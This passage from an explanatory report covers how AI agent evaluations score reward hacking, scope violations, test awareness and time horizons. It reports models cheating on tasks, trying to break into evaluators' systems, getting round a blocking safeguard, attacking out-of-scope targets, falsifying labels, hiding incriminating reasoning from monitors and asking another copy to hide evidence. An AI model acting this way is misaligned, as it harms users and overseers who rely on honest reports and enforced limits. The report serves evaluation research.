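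METR still assessed the model's risk, relying on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol wasn't significantly beyond the state of the art and wouldn't enable fully automated AI research. That's a sensible best guess, but a trend is poor evidence against a sudden jump, and an outside evaluation is less independent when it relies on the developer's own figures. OpenAI also had to approve the post before publication, though METR says it didn't change any conclusions as a result.

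### What each way of counting assumes

Suppose an agent honestly solves a share h of its tasks, cheats on a share k, and honestly fails the rest. If it could have solved a share r of the cheated tasks without cheating, its true success rate is

h + rk.

Nobody observes r, and each rule amounts to a different guess about it. The last column shows the score when h and k are both 30%.

| Rule | Score | Implied value of r | Example |
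|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | h | 0 | 30% |
| Discard | h/(1 − k) | The success rate on the other tasks | 43% |
| Success | h + k | 1 | 60% |

Counting cheating as failure makes sense for someone who wants the work done, since the agent didn't do it. But the rule is likely to underestimate capability. If cheating uses less than half the tokens of honest work, an agent may well cheat on tasks it could have solved. Like false failures in unit tests, this underestimate can make a dangerous model look safer than it is.

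Counting cheating as success credits the agent for work it didn't do. The 270-hour figure is therefore almost no evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol can complete a seven-week programming project. Cyber tests are a partial exception, because breaking into a test system is itself a form of hacking. In one cyber task that AISI had accidentally made impossible to solve, the agent tried to get into AISI's evaluation systems from an outside service and set off a security alert. Recording only a "fail" for that run would omit the attempted break-in, which was the most important thing that happened in it.

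Discarding the runs where the agent cheated can bias the score, because the remaining runs aren't a random sample. An agent that cheats only when it is stuck would have failed those tasks anyway (r = 0). In the example, the true rate would then be 30%, but the score after discarding would be 43%. An agent that cheats wherever a shortcut is easy might do so equally often on tasks it can and can't solve. Discarding would then cause little bias, but it would still leave less data.

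GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating left METR with no usable data for several informative long tasks. According to The Decoder, only five of the suite's 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more. METR usually runs each task six times, so those five tasks would give only 30 runs, which helps explain why the interval extends to 11,400 hours.

A better solution is to close the loophole and run the task again. This takes time, and testers have to repeat it whenever a new model finds another loophole. Results from the changed task may also be harder to compare with older ones.

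Smith's *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code* reports an earlier case of the same problem. GPT-5.4's time horizon was supposedly 5.7 hours when cheating counted as failure and 13 hours when it counted as success. These figures call for caution because the article is AI-generated, attributes them to an unnamed observer, and wrongly describes the time horizon as how long a model can work on its own. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* records that METR added GPT-5.4 on April 10, 2026, but its text gives neither number.

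If the figures are correct, the choice of rule for scoring cheating multiplied the estimate by about 2.3 for GPT-5.4 and by about 24 for GPT-5.6 Sol. METR considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and a few runs can greatly change an estimate in that range, so the larger multiplier wouldn't mean that cheating had become ten times as common.

### How testers find cheating

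METR uses language models and keyword searches to flag suspicious runs, and its staff also flag some by hand. Several human reviewers then check the flagged runs and decide their scores. This process is better at removing false alarms than at finding missed cases, because the reviewers only check runs that have been flagged.

Missed cases push the score up. If testers catch a share s of the cheating and count it as failure, the measured success rate is

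h + (1 − s)k.

If an agent passes 30% of its runs honestly and another 30% by cheating, and a monitor catches 60% of the cheating, counting the detected runs as failures gives a score of 42%. The score would be 30% if the monitor caught all the cheating. Discarding the detected runs instead gives 51%, compared with 43% if all the cheating were caught. If two agents are equally good at honest work and cheat equally often, the one that hides its cheating better gets the higher score.

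METR (2025) built a dataset called MALT from 10,919 agent runs to measure how much monitors miss. The best monitors caught 80% to 90% of the runs with cheating or deliberate underperformance, while wrongly flagging 5% of harmless runs. Access to the agent's written reasoning did little to help them detect cheating, probably because cheating tends to show up in the code or other output. It helped much more with deliberate underperformance, which may leave no trace in the finished work.

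These monitors may do worse in practice. MALT has only 103 cases of unprompted cheating, and METR found them partly by looking for suspicious words and implausible scores, so the dataset probably lacks subtle cheating that leads to a believable score. METR also estimates that about 6% of the 8,229 runs it presumed harmless but didn't review, or nearly 500, have the wrong label, though not all of these necessarily involve cheating. METR tested the monitors only on reviewed runs.

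AISI used a language model to read whole trajectories from its cyber evaluations and found that every model it tested tried to cheat some of the time. AISI treats the rates as lower bounds because the language model may miss cases. Asking the agents was not a reliable alternative, because they didn't consistently admit to the attempts and described them as wrong less than half the time. Reading their reasoning wasn't reliable either. Models often cheated without mentioning it there, and sometimes considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

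AISI also reviews trajectories by hand for its published capability results. It says that, to the best of its knowledge, no model has cheated in those results without getting caught. It can't be certain, because testers could have missed some cases.

### Tasks that no honest agent can pass

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids most of the detection problem by making honest success impossible. It takes tasks from SWE-bench Verified and from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming puzzles, and changes the unit tests to contradict the written descriptions. For example, a description may imply that the answer is 2 while the test requires 3. Under the instructions, the agent must leave the tests alone, and must stop and explain if they look wrong. An agent that follows these instructions fails, so any pass counts as cheating.

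One version of the changes altered a single expected result, and the other added a test that contradicted an existing one. To make sure the SWE-bench tasks were impossible, Zhong and colleagues removed any that the original human fix or an empty patch could pass. This left 349 tasks in each version.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one altered result and 54% of those with contradictory tests, but only 2.9% of the puzzles with one altered result. The puzzle runs used a simpler harness without tools, which may explain some of the difference. On the SWE-bench tasks, a harness with more tools raised both honest scores and cheating rates.

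Harder tasks didn't lead to more cheating. Models cheated most on the impossible versions of tasks that were originally easy, perhaps because an agent has to understand a large program before it can find a shortcut. The extra opportunities to cheat on long tasks therefore seem to come from the tools and files involved, not just from difficulty.

Small changes in the setup had large effects. The table gives cheating rates on the version with contradictory tests.

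| Change in the setup | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions (puzzles) | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter instructions (SWE-bench) | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Stricter instructions (SWE-bench) | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
| Option to stop and call for a human (SWE-bench) | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| Option to stop and call for a human (SWE-bench) | o3 | 49% | 12% |
| No further attempts after feedback (SWE-bench) | Average of all models | 38% | 33% |

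The option to call for a human helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1. The last row suggests that agents sometimes cheat only after honest attempts fail, and in those cases discarding the runs overstates capability. Hiding the tests reduced passes to nearly zero but also lowered honest scores. Most of the few remaining passes seemed to come from agents writing code to handle unexpected cases, so a pass isn't always proof of cheating.

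Better instructions don't always reduce cheating. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview from the AI risk research institute MIRI, lists a cheating rate of 80% under the original prompt and 95% under a prompt that asked for only the methods the task's designer probably intended.

*ImpossibleBench* also tests monitors rigorously, because the testers know which runs involved cheating. Monitors based on Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on the puzzles, but 42% to 65% on the SWE-bench tasks. In one case, the monitor accepted the agent's excuse that it broke the specification to keep old code working. Current models may be better monitors, but they would also have to monitor more capable agents.

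Zhong and colleagues conclude that stronger models generally cheat more, although the newer Claude models cheated less than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. As with other propensity scores, part of this pattern may reflect capability, because getting past a contradictory test takes skill. To separate propensity from capability, *Countdown-Code* (2026) divides the number of cheating solutions by the number of solutions that pass the visible tests, instead of by the number of runs. But on an impossible task, every passing solution counts as cheating, so this correction would give 100% for any model that passed at all.

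Newer benchmarks use tasks that do have an honest solution. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gives agents 30 programming tasks, ranging from a small parser to an entire operating system kernel. Visible tests check each feature separately, and hidden tests check whether the features work together. The benchmark measures cheating by the drop in pass rate from the visible tests to the hidden ones. Every frontier agent passed almost all the visible tests, and smaller models had larger drops.

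*SpecBench* measures something different from the benchmark on which stronger models cheated more, so its larger drops for smaller models may not contradict that finding. *Countdown-Code* cautions that passing visible tests and failing hidden ones isn't enough to establish cheating. An honest but weaker programmer would also write features that work separately and break when combined, so the larger drops may mostly reflect capability.

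*BAITBENCH* (2026) avoids some of this ambiguity by planting an optional shortcut in machine-learning tasks. The shortcut works on the public part of the data but not on a held-out part. Since the testers know the shortcut, they can link a gap between the two scores to a particular cause. They still can't tell from the gap alone whether the agent knew it was taking a shortcut.

### A flaw in the test or a property of the model

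One view is that a cheating rate mainly measures the test, because agents need a loophole to raise their scores this way and an ambiguous rule to break it by mistake. METR thinks that prompts and the exact wording of tasks affect the rates. GPT-5's rate fell from 92% to 1% on the same puzzles when only the instructions changed, which fits this view well. AISI also found that models sometimes described their cheating as allowed, possibly because they had misunderstood the rules.

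But better tests wouldn't eliminate cheating. METR had tried out its tasks on people and AI agents beforehand to make the instructions clear and cheating difficult. In *SWE-Marathon*, agents tried to cheat on most of the audited tasks even though it never earned them credit. Models also cheat at different rates on the same tasks. AISI found no clear relationship between these rates and the models' capability, and it attributes much of the variation to how developers train them.

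METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) goes further and argues that the models knew users didn't want this behaviour, because they disavowed it when asked. AISI's later results make it less certain that this is true of all models. But whether an agent understood that it was breaking a rule may not matter much for safety if it would do the same thing on a company's network. In August 2026, METR published an investigation of how AI agents behaved in a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

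A cheating rate depends on both the model and the test. It can help compare models on the same test, or tests using the same model, but neither comparison gives the rate to expect in ordinary use. Transformer reports that when OpenAI replayed real coding tasks from its own employees, GPT-5.6 Sol did something a user would probably object to strongly in about 1 in 400 of them. That figure includes behavior other than cheating, yet it is far below the cheating rates on *ImpossibleBench*, where the only way to pass is to cheat. It is still worrying for a company that runs thousands of such tasks a day.

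A low or falling cheating rate is also hard to interpret. METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating partly reassuring because it was fairly open and OpenAI had itself detected and reported similar incidents, which suggested that OpenAI would also notice more serious misbehaviour. METR would be more worried if a future model showed much less cheating, since the model might have learned to avoid detection. In some of the incidents OpenAI reported, the model had already tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence.

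Apollo Research, which also tested GPT-5.6 Sol, found that the model mentioned being in a test far less often than GPT-5.5 did. According to Transformer, OpenAI's documentation leaves open whether the model notices tests less often or notices them without saying so. METR thinks outside testers can't settle this kind of question with the usual pre-release tests, because they would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

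## Scoring how the agent behaved along the way

Besides cheating, an agent can misbehave during a task by reading private messages, deleting someone's data, spending money without asking or attacking a computer unrelated to the task. The finished work may show no sign of this, so testers who care about it need a conduct score.

### From an unwanted action to a rate

To build a conduct score, testers define an unwanted action, create a situation in which the agent could take it, run the agent many times, and count the runs in which it does. In the shop example, the unwanted action could be changing any file outside the payments folder, and the testers could give the agent a reason to change one by putting a useful setting in the shared settings file. If the agent changes an outside file in 12 of 200 runs, its violation rate is 6%.

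How a test defines bad behavior can alone change the measured rate more than tenfold. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, a feature called Auto-review uses a second model to block commands it classifies as unsafe and tell the agent not to try anything similar. In one test from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), each run begins just after Auto-review has blocked a command. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get past the block in 5% of runs. It nearly always just retried a similar command, but in 0.3% of all runs it exploited a gap in Auto-review's settings. OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra lists only a figure of 0.29% for what appears to be the same test. Astra never tried to get past the block in either way, so it ranks ahead of Sol under both definitions.

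Each run starts at the barrier, so every run gives the agent an opportunity to misbehave. If runs started earlier, an agent that never reached the barrier would look well behaved. But the rate also depends on the kind of barrier. When the agent instead met a warning from its environment, such as an access-denied error, Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. OpenAI notes that most of these situations were low-stakes.

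Safeguards also affect scores. On OpenAI's internal test of safe computer use, switching on Auto-review reduced Sol's rate of bad outcomes from 22.0% to 4.3% and Astra's from 2.4% to 1.8%. Results without safeguards are better evidence of a model's own propensities, while results with them are closer to what a customer would experience.

Testers also have to choose whether to count runs that contain a violation or the violations themselves. In July 2026, agents in one of AISI's cyber evaluations acted against real systems on the internet. AISI found 19 actions beyond the test's limits in 10 of 122 runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them in nine of its 43 runs, and Sol took two in one of its 35. For Mythos 5, that means 21% of runs contained a violation, and there were about 40 violations per 100 runs. The share of runs shows how often a job goes wrong, while the number of violations better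 indicates how much there is to clean up afterwards.

Longer runs give an agent more chances to misbehave. With a 1 in 10,000 chance of a violation at each step, a run of 100 steps has about a 1% chance of containing one, and a run of 1,000 steps has about a 9.5% chance. The per-run violation rate on short tasks therefore probably understates the rate on long ones.

### Thirty-three rules per task

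A conduct test can also check many ordinary rules at once. *OctoBench* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether coding agents follow all the instructions that apply to them, including those from the user, the harness, the project's policy files, tool descriptions and notes from earlier sessions. The benchmark has 217 tasks in three harnesses (Claude Code, Kilo and Droid).

To write the checks, Ding and colleagues had an agent based on GPT-5.1 attempt each task 16 times. GPT-5.1 then turned the rules that came up in those attempts into yes-or-no questions, which people helped review. This produced 7,098 checks, or about 33 per task. The rules for a task never contradict one another, and a capable agent can follow them all. A rule that applies only in certain circumstances counts only when those circumstances arise.

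Three model judges read each trajectory and decide whether the agent passed each check. The benchmark reports the average share of checks passed and the share of tasks on which the agent passed every check.

The eight models passed between 80% and 86% of the checks but complied fully on only 10% to 28% of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 did best on both measures but still broke an average of four or five rules per task. Some rules matter more than others, but every check on a task has the same weight, so a formatting rule would count as much as a ban on touching certain files.

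The ranking depended on the harness. In Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied fully on 16.7% of tasks and Gemini 3 Pro on 14.8%. In Kilo, the figures were 4.4% and 15.2%. Even if the tasks are harder in one harness than in another, that can't explain why the two models changed places.

Like other rubrics, *OctoBench* can miss misconduct that nobody foresaw. Its checks come from what one reference agent encountered, so they may leave out kinds that this agent had no occasion to commit.

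### Conflicts with no rule to break

Sometimes no rule settles what an agent should do. To find customers a shop has charged twice, an agent could search their private messages for complaints, or it could protect their privacy and work more slowly from the payment records. *Agent-ValueBench* has 4,335 tasks built around conflicts like this, in 394 simulated environments. The instructions don't mention the conflict, which becomes visible only through what the agent does.

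For each task, Dong and colleagues prepared two example trajectories, one favouring each of the two values. They turned the differences into rubric items, which a model judge grades 0, 1 or 2. An agent's score for a value is based on the weighted average of its grades. The two values are scored separately, so an agent can do well on both. Dong and colleagues then compare the two scores across many tasks to rank the agent's priorities.

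The 14 models had similar priorities. In a set of everyday values, privacy came in the bottom two for every model. Changing the harness shifted the results by an amount that varied by model, and adding instruction files called skills shifted them more. Dong and colleagues also gave four models the same conflicts as multiple-choice questions. Their answers often favoured different values than their actions as agents did, which is a good reason to observe an agent's conduct instead of asking about it.

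Privacy's rank depends on what it conflicted with in these tasks, so a low rank doesn't measure how often agents violate privacy. Models generated the tasks, and psychologists then checked and corrected them. The benchmark is more useful for showing how agents resolve conflicts than for showing whether they are safe.

### Two scope tests with opposite rankings

In 2026, OpenAI and AISI both tested whether GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra stayed within an authorised scope, and they ranked the two models in opposite orders. The rankings differed even though this behaviour seems easier to measure, because testers can define the boundary in advance.

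OpenAI's test uses the hardest problems from ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents try to turn known software flaws into working attacks. To solve a problem, the agent has to get a secret text called a flag from an authorised target. OpenAI put a second copy of the flag in a nearby part of the testing system as a honeypot (a trap that looks useful). Getting this copy takes about as much work as solving one of the easier ExploitGym problems. In its launch post, OpenAI reports that Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did.

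AISI's test simulates difficult cyber challenges in which earlier attempts have failed and someone seems to have left internet access on by accident. It measures whether the agent attacks software outside the challenge. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, Sol in 6.3% and the older GPT-5.5 in none.

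| | OpenAI's honeypot test | AISI's simulation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48% | 6.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 29.2% |
| Forbidden target | A planted service in the testing system | Simulated software on a simulated internet |
| Stated limits | No explicit ban on the planted service | No explicit ban on using the internet |
| Environment | Working test software | Language models imitate the tools' responses |
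| Version of Astra | As OpenAI reported it at launch | A version from before the public release |
| Safeguards | Production safeguards off | Cyber classifiers off |
| What counts | Going beyond the authorised target | Completing an attack outside the scope |

Chance is an unlikely explanation. If AISI ran each model the same number of times, it needed at least 48 runs of each to get both 29.2% and 6.3%. Even with only 48, the 23-point gap would be about three times its standard error. OpenAI's gap is even larger. The safeguards were also similar, since both testers wanted to measure the model's own behaviour.

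The different ways of counting could explain part of the reversal. AISI counts completed attacks, which require skill as well as willingness, and Astra is much better at cyber tasks than Sol. Some of Sol's runs may contain failed attempts. But the difference in counting can't explain Astra's zero in the honeypot test, because an agent with its skills could surely have reached the planted flag at least sometimes. Astra made no attempt, and it solved the assigned problem legitimately in 1.3% of runs.

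The wording of the scope has a very large effect on how often the agent goes outside it. In some earlier AISI results that OpenAI published in the system card, Astra went out of scope in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they ruled it out more explicitly. Later that month, AISI published a higher figure of 29.2%. That figure counts only completed attacks, so a broader definition can't explain the rise. AISI had probably changed the scenarios or some other part of the setup.

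A similar ambiguity may have contributed to the July incident on the real internet. The test's instructions listed the networks the agents could attack, but OpenAI notes that nobody had told the agents what they could use the open internet for.

Astra also often asked for permission before acting, which neither Sol nor GPT-5.5 ever did. The only reply was an automated message telling it to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even when it noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Its violation rate might be much lower than 29.2% in a workplace where someone answers such questions and can refuse permission. The simulation is more realistic for an agent working alone overnight.

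OpenAI's two publications also give different rates for how often Sol went out of scope in the honeypot test, though both are about half. The system card reports 55.4% at maximum reasoning effort, while the table in the launch post lists 48.2% and notes that scores are "the maximum at any effort". The figures are compatible if "maximum" means the best score and Sol behaved better at a lower effort setting.

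In these tests, Astra is less likely than Sol to take a planted shortcut inside a testing system, but more likely to complete an attack on simulated outside software when nobody has clearly forbidden it. Neither result supports a general claim that one model respects its scope more than the other. OpenAI penalised cheating and unauthorised actions in training, and the effect may have carried over better to the planted service than to the outside software. OpenAI built the honeypot test after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, but says it didn't create honeypots for training.

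The tests also don't measure the rate to expect in ordinary use, because both used unusually hard tasks with safeguards switched off. AISI based its scenarios on attacks that models had already carried out. It considers this method useful but says finding new kinds of failure is still an unsolved problem.

### How many runs a rare violation needs

An agent that scores 0% for violations may still commit them occasionally. If each run independently has probability p of a violation, the chance of seeing none in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 100 clean runs, the true rate could therefore still be about 3%.

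The same formula shows how easily testers can miss a rare violation.

| True rate | Chance of at least one in 100 runs | Chance of at least one in 1,000 runs | Runs for a 95% chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | Over 99.9% | About 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.5% | 63% | About 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 9.5% | About 30,000 |

GPT-5.5's clean record in AISI's simulation may mean little. If AISI ran it only 48 times, the true rate could be as high as 6%, about the same as Sol's. Astra's record of no attacks in the honeypot test is stronger evidence. OpenAI says Astra arguably tried to contact other agents in 0.2% of cases there, which implies at least 400 runs, so its true attack rate in that test is probably below 1%.

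Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, ran one of its tests of Astra enough times to catch a rare violation. In a simulated research project, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17%. Sol had done so in 36 of 100. With only 100 runs of Astra, Apollo would have had an 84% chance of seeing no falsification. Apollo also ran 20,000 versions in which the prompt explained the harm that false labels would do, and Astra did not falsify labels in any of them. The true rate in those versions could still be 0.015%.

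All these runs used variants of one scenario. As in a capability test, more runs can't make up for a narrow choice of tasks. A thousand runs spread over 200 scenarios would have a better chance of finding one in which the agent misbehaves.

Comparing two low rates takes even more data. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a violation rate has halved from 0.1% to 0.05%, testers need about 47,000 runs of each model. Few benchmarks of long tasks could include that many runs.

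OpenAI gets numbers of this size by replaying its employees' coding tasks, as it had already done with Sol. This time it gave Sol and Astra the conversations from 54,218 tasks, without the final turn, and had each model produce that turn while a language model simulated the tools' responses. OpenAI's monitor flagged seriously objectionable actions, such as disabling a monitoring system, in 73 of Sol's runs (0.135%) and 34 of Astra's (0.063%). Because these counts are small, the true reduction in flags could be anywhere from about 30% to 69%.

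Actual misbehaviour may not have fallen by as much, because the monitor relied on the models' written reasoning and OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning is less likely to contain incriminating information. If the monitor caught 80% of Sol's violations but only 37% of Astra's, the two models would have the same true violation rate. OpenAI thinks a monitor could usually identify highly destructive actions from the actions alone, so such a large drop in detection is less plausible for those, though it remains possible for subtler violations.

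The replay probably represents ordinary work better than the honeypot does, at least within OpenAI. But it covers only the last turn of each task, so it may miss problems that build up over a long session.

### When the agent recognises the test

More runs don't help if the agent behaves differently because it knows it is in a test. Suppose it recognises the test in a share t of runs. If it breaks a rule at rate a in those runs and at rate u in the others, the measured rate is

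m = ta + (1 − t)u.

In real use there is no test to recognise, so the agent misbehaves at rate u. If it always behaves well when it recognises a test (a = 0), then u = m/(1 − t). An agent that recognises half of its tests then misbehaves twice as often in real use as in testing, and one that recognises 98% of them misbehaves 50 times as often.

*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, a 2025 study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, provides good evidence that recognizing a test affects how a model behaves. Special training reduced the rate at which OpenAI's o3 took covert actions, such as secretly withholding information, from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model's reasoning often included remarks that it might be in a test. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers increased this awareness and more common when they reduced it. Part of the improvement may therefore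 have come from the model getting better at recognizing tests.

Newer models often mention tests in their reasoning. In Apollo's 2026 evaluation, Astra did so in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same effort setting. At maximum effort, Astra's rate was 50.6%. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour weren't substantial evidence for or against its alignment, given the model's high awareness of being tested and the three days Apollo had for testing.

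That may be slightly too cautious for the falsified labels. If Astra behaved well whenever it recognised the test and otherwise falsified labels as often as Sol, it would have had to recognise the test in 99.5% of runs to get its rate down to 0.17%, about twice the highest rate at which it mentioned being tested. But an agent can recognise a test without writing that down. Transformer reports that AISI found Astra can solve maths problems that would take a human expert about half an hour, without any written reasoning. Astra also seems more likely to keep incriminating information out of its reasoning when it suspects someone is watching.

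*OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* similarly objects that Astra may have avoided the honeypot because it recognised the test. OpenAI's own analysis partly supports this, since Astra often reasoned about how the test worked, although mostly about whether its assigned problem was deliberately impossible. But Sol also reasoned about how the honeypot itself was constructed, and it still attacked the honeypot about half the time. Recognition alone therefore doesn't produce good behaviour, and a difference in recognition can explain at most part of the gap between the two models.

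Recognizing a simulation can also make a model look worse. Astra often considered whether AISI's environment was simulated and sometimes correctly spotted mistakes in the simulation. If it attacked only because it had worked out that no real system was at risk, the 29.2% figure greatly overstates the danger. AISI regards this as the main limitation of its result. But an agent that attacks only what it believes is simulated is still dangerous if it is sometimes wrong, and in earlier security incidents, models from other companies went out of scope after wrongly deciding that parts of their environment were simulated.

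Long tasks make it easier for an agent to recognise that it is being tested, because an agent with tools can investigate its surroundings. In April 2026, AISI reported that an agent in one of its isolated test environments had identified AISI by name, inferred who was operating it and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research.

Replaying real work seems to make a test harder to recognise. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of OpenAI's replayed tasks, far less often than in Apollo's tests. The rate in the original conversations was 0.76%, so the replay was still less convincing than real use. OpenAI also asked a model to pick the genuine trajectory from pairs of one original and one replay. It wrongly chose Astra's replay 42.6% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Among tasks in which neither model mentioned a test, Astra had 57% fewer serious flags than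 Sol, compared with 53% fewer overall. This is mildly reassuring, though again a model may recognise a test without writing that down.

### The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

Tests of how an agent behaves can stop its release. On September 28, 2026, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

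Neither the names of those tests nor a violation rate appears to be public. AISI published its simulation results on the same day, but they concern GPT-6 Astra, so they can't explain the decision. It is unclear whether GPT-6.1 Astra behaved worse than its predecessor or OpenAI's tests had become harder. OpenAI had updated some of its alignment evaluations less than a week earlier, and a new version of a test can expose a fault that the older model also had.

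OpenAI later released GPT-6.2 Astra, which *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents as the company's new frontier model. According to OpenAI's system card, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, but it was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports and showed more signs of recognising tests. The blog post argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because thezvi expects such tests to become more misleading over time. This would follow if recognising tests more often led the model to commit fewer violations, as test awareness did for o3. If it instead made the model more willing to attack targets it believed were fake, the same scores could hide an improvement.

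## Combining task scores into a time horizon or an index

Testers get hundreds or thousands of results for each model, but most readers see only one number. The simplest summary is the percentage of tasks passed. But that percentage depends on how hard the tasks are, and it stops rising once models pass nearly all of them, so it can't show how far a 2026 model is ahead of a 2023 model. METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index both try to put models from different years on one scale.

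### Timing people and fitting a curve

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Its 170 tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest 66 take people 1 to 30 seconds and involve a single step, such as picking the shell script out of four file names. Most of the others take between a minute and 30 hours. Looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia takes about a minute, and writing a script that converts data from one format to another takes 56 minutes. One of the longest resembles the shop's problem, since the programmer has to process payments from different time zones and currencies without duplicating any. It takes a person 23 hours 37 minutes, according to Marcus in *The latest AI scaling graph*.

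METR timed skilled professionals, who had about five years of relevant experience on average, while they attempted the tasks. As Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe the method, a task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. This kind of average works on ratios, so times of two hours and eight hours give four hours. METR then runs each model on each task several times, records the passes and failures, and fits the curve

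P(success) = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t)).

Here t is the time the task takes a human, h is the model's 50% time horizon, β is the steepness of the curve, and σ is the logistic function. This is the standard formula from psychological testing again, with human time in place of difficulty and the horizon in place of ability. When t equals h, the expression inside σ is zero and the chance of success is 50%. Because the curve uses the logarithm of task length, each doubling of length divides the model's odds of success by the same number.

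### Claude Opus 4.5 at 50% and 80%

On METR's original suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% time horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. These two points are enough to recover the whole curve. The odds of success are 4 to 1 at 80% and even at 50%, and the two lengths are log₂(289/27), or 3.42, doublings apart. So

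β = ln 4 / 3.42 ≈ 0.41,

and each doubling of length divides the odds by e^0.41, or about 1.5. On tasks twice as long as its horizon, the model would succeed 40% of the time, and on tasks half as long, 60% of the time.

Claude Opus 4.5 has a shallow curve of success rate against task length. Its 50% horizon is almost eleven times as long as its 80% horizon, whereas Kwa and colleagues found a ratio of roughly five.

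In 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simpler model, in which an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task. Its success rate then decays like a radioactive substance, with the 50% horizon as the half-life:

P(success) = 2^(−t/h).

The 80% horizon is h × log₂(1/0.8), or 0.32h. For Claude Opus 4.5, that would be 93 minutes, more than three times the 27 minutes METR measured.

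The most likely reason for the gap is that tasks of the same length aren't equally hard for an agent. Suppose an agent has a constant failure rate on each kind of task, but its half-life is 1 hour on half of the tasks and 20 hours on the other half. Its 50% horizon over all the tasks is about 3.2 hours and its 80% horizon is about 41 minutes. The ratio between them is 4.7, which is close to the usual figure in METR's data, while a single failure rate would give 3.1.

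Nguyen and Fithian found direct evidence of such differences. In METR's data, 83% of the sets of repeated runs by one model on one task were all passes or all failures. The expected share would have been about 60% if length alone determined the chance of success and every run were independent. An agent with a five-hour horizon is therefore closer to one that nearly always manages some five-hour jobs and nearly always fails others than to one with an even chance on each. The shop's owner could make good use of such an agent if he knew which jobs it could do, but he can't tell that from their length alone.

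### Why the curve gives no 99% horizon

Success rates of 50% and even 80% are far too low for most unsupervised work. Extending the fitted curve to 99% gives an estimate that may not be reliable.

| Success rate | Horizon from METR's curve | Horizon with a constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 h 49 min | 4 h 49 min |
| 80% | 27 min | 93 min |
| 90% | 7 min | 44 min |
| 99% | 7 seconds | 4 min |

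Both columns start from the same 50% horizon, but their 99% horizons differ by a factor of nearly 40. The difference comes entirely from the assumed shape of the curve.

Better data at high success rates would settle the matter, but METR's suite is too small to provide them. By the rule of three, showing a success rate of at least 99% at one task length takes about 300 independent successes with no failures. The suite that replaced the original in January 2026 has 228 tasks across all lengths. Repeating runs on the same task adds little when most of them give the same result.

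Faulty tasks are another obstacle. If the tests reject correct work on one task in 50, a perfect agent scores 98% and cannot reach 99% at any task length. The suite's seven-second tasks are questions like the one about the shell script, which don't require a model to act as an agent. Anyone who needs an agent to be right 99 times out of 100 has to measure its reliability on the job it will do.

### How far off a horizon can be

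A shallow curve also magnifies errors in the measured success rate. With Claude Opus 4.5's slope, raising the success rate at a given task length from 50% to 60% doubles the time horizon. A success rate measured on 30 tasks has a standard error of 9 percentage points, so chance could nearly double or halve the estimated horizon.

At the long end there are far fewer than 30 tasks. Only five of the 228 take 16 hours or more. Lee explains that METR needs both tasks a model can do and tasks it can't do to bracket its ability. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, so few were left to set an upper bound on its ability. METR estimated its time horizon at 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours, and David Rein of METR warned that the measurement was "extremely noisy". The tasks also fall into 79 families of similar tasks, so they provide less information than 228 unrelated tasks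 would, and METR gives large families less weight to account for this. METR (2026) called the suite nearly saturated in a progress report.

The human times also contain errors. Typically about four people attempted each task. METR had no valid timings for 29% of the tasks, often because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate instead. METR treats all of these times as exact when it calculates its intervals.

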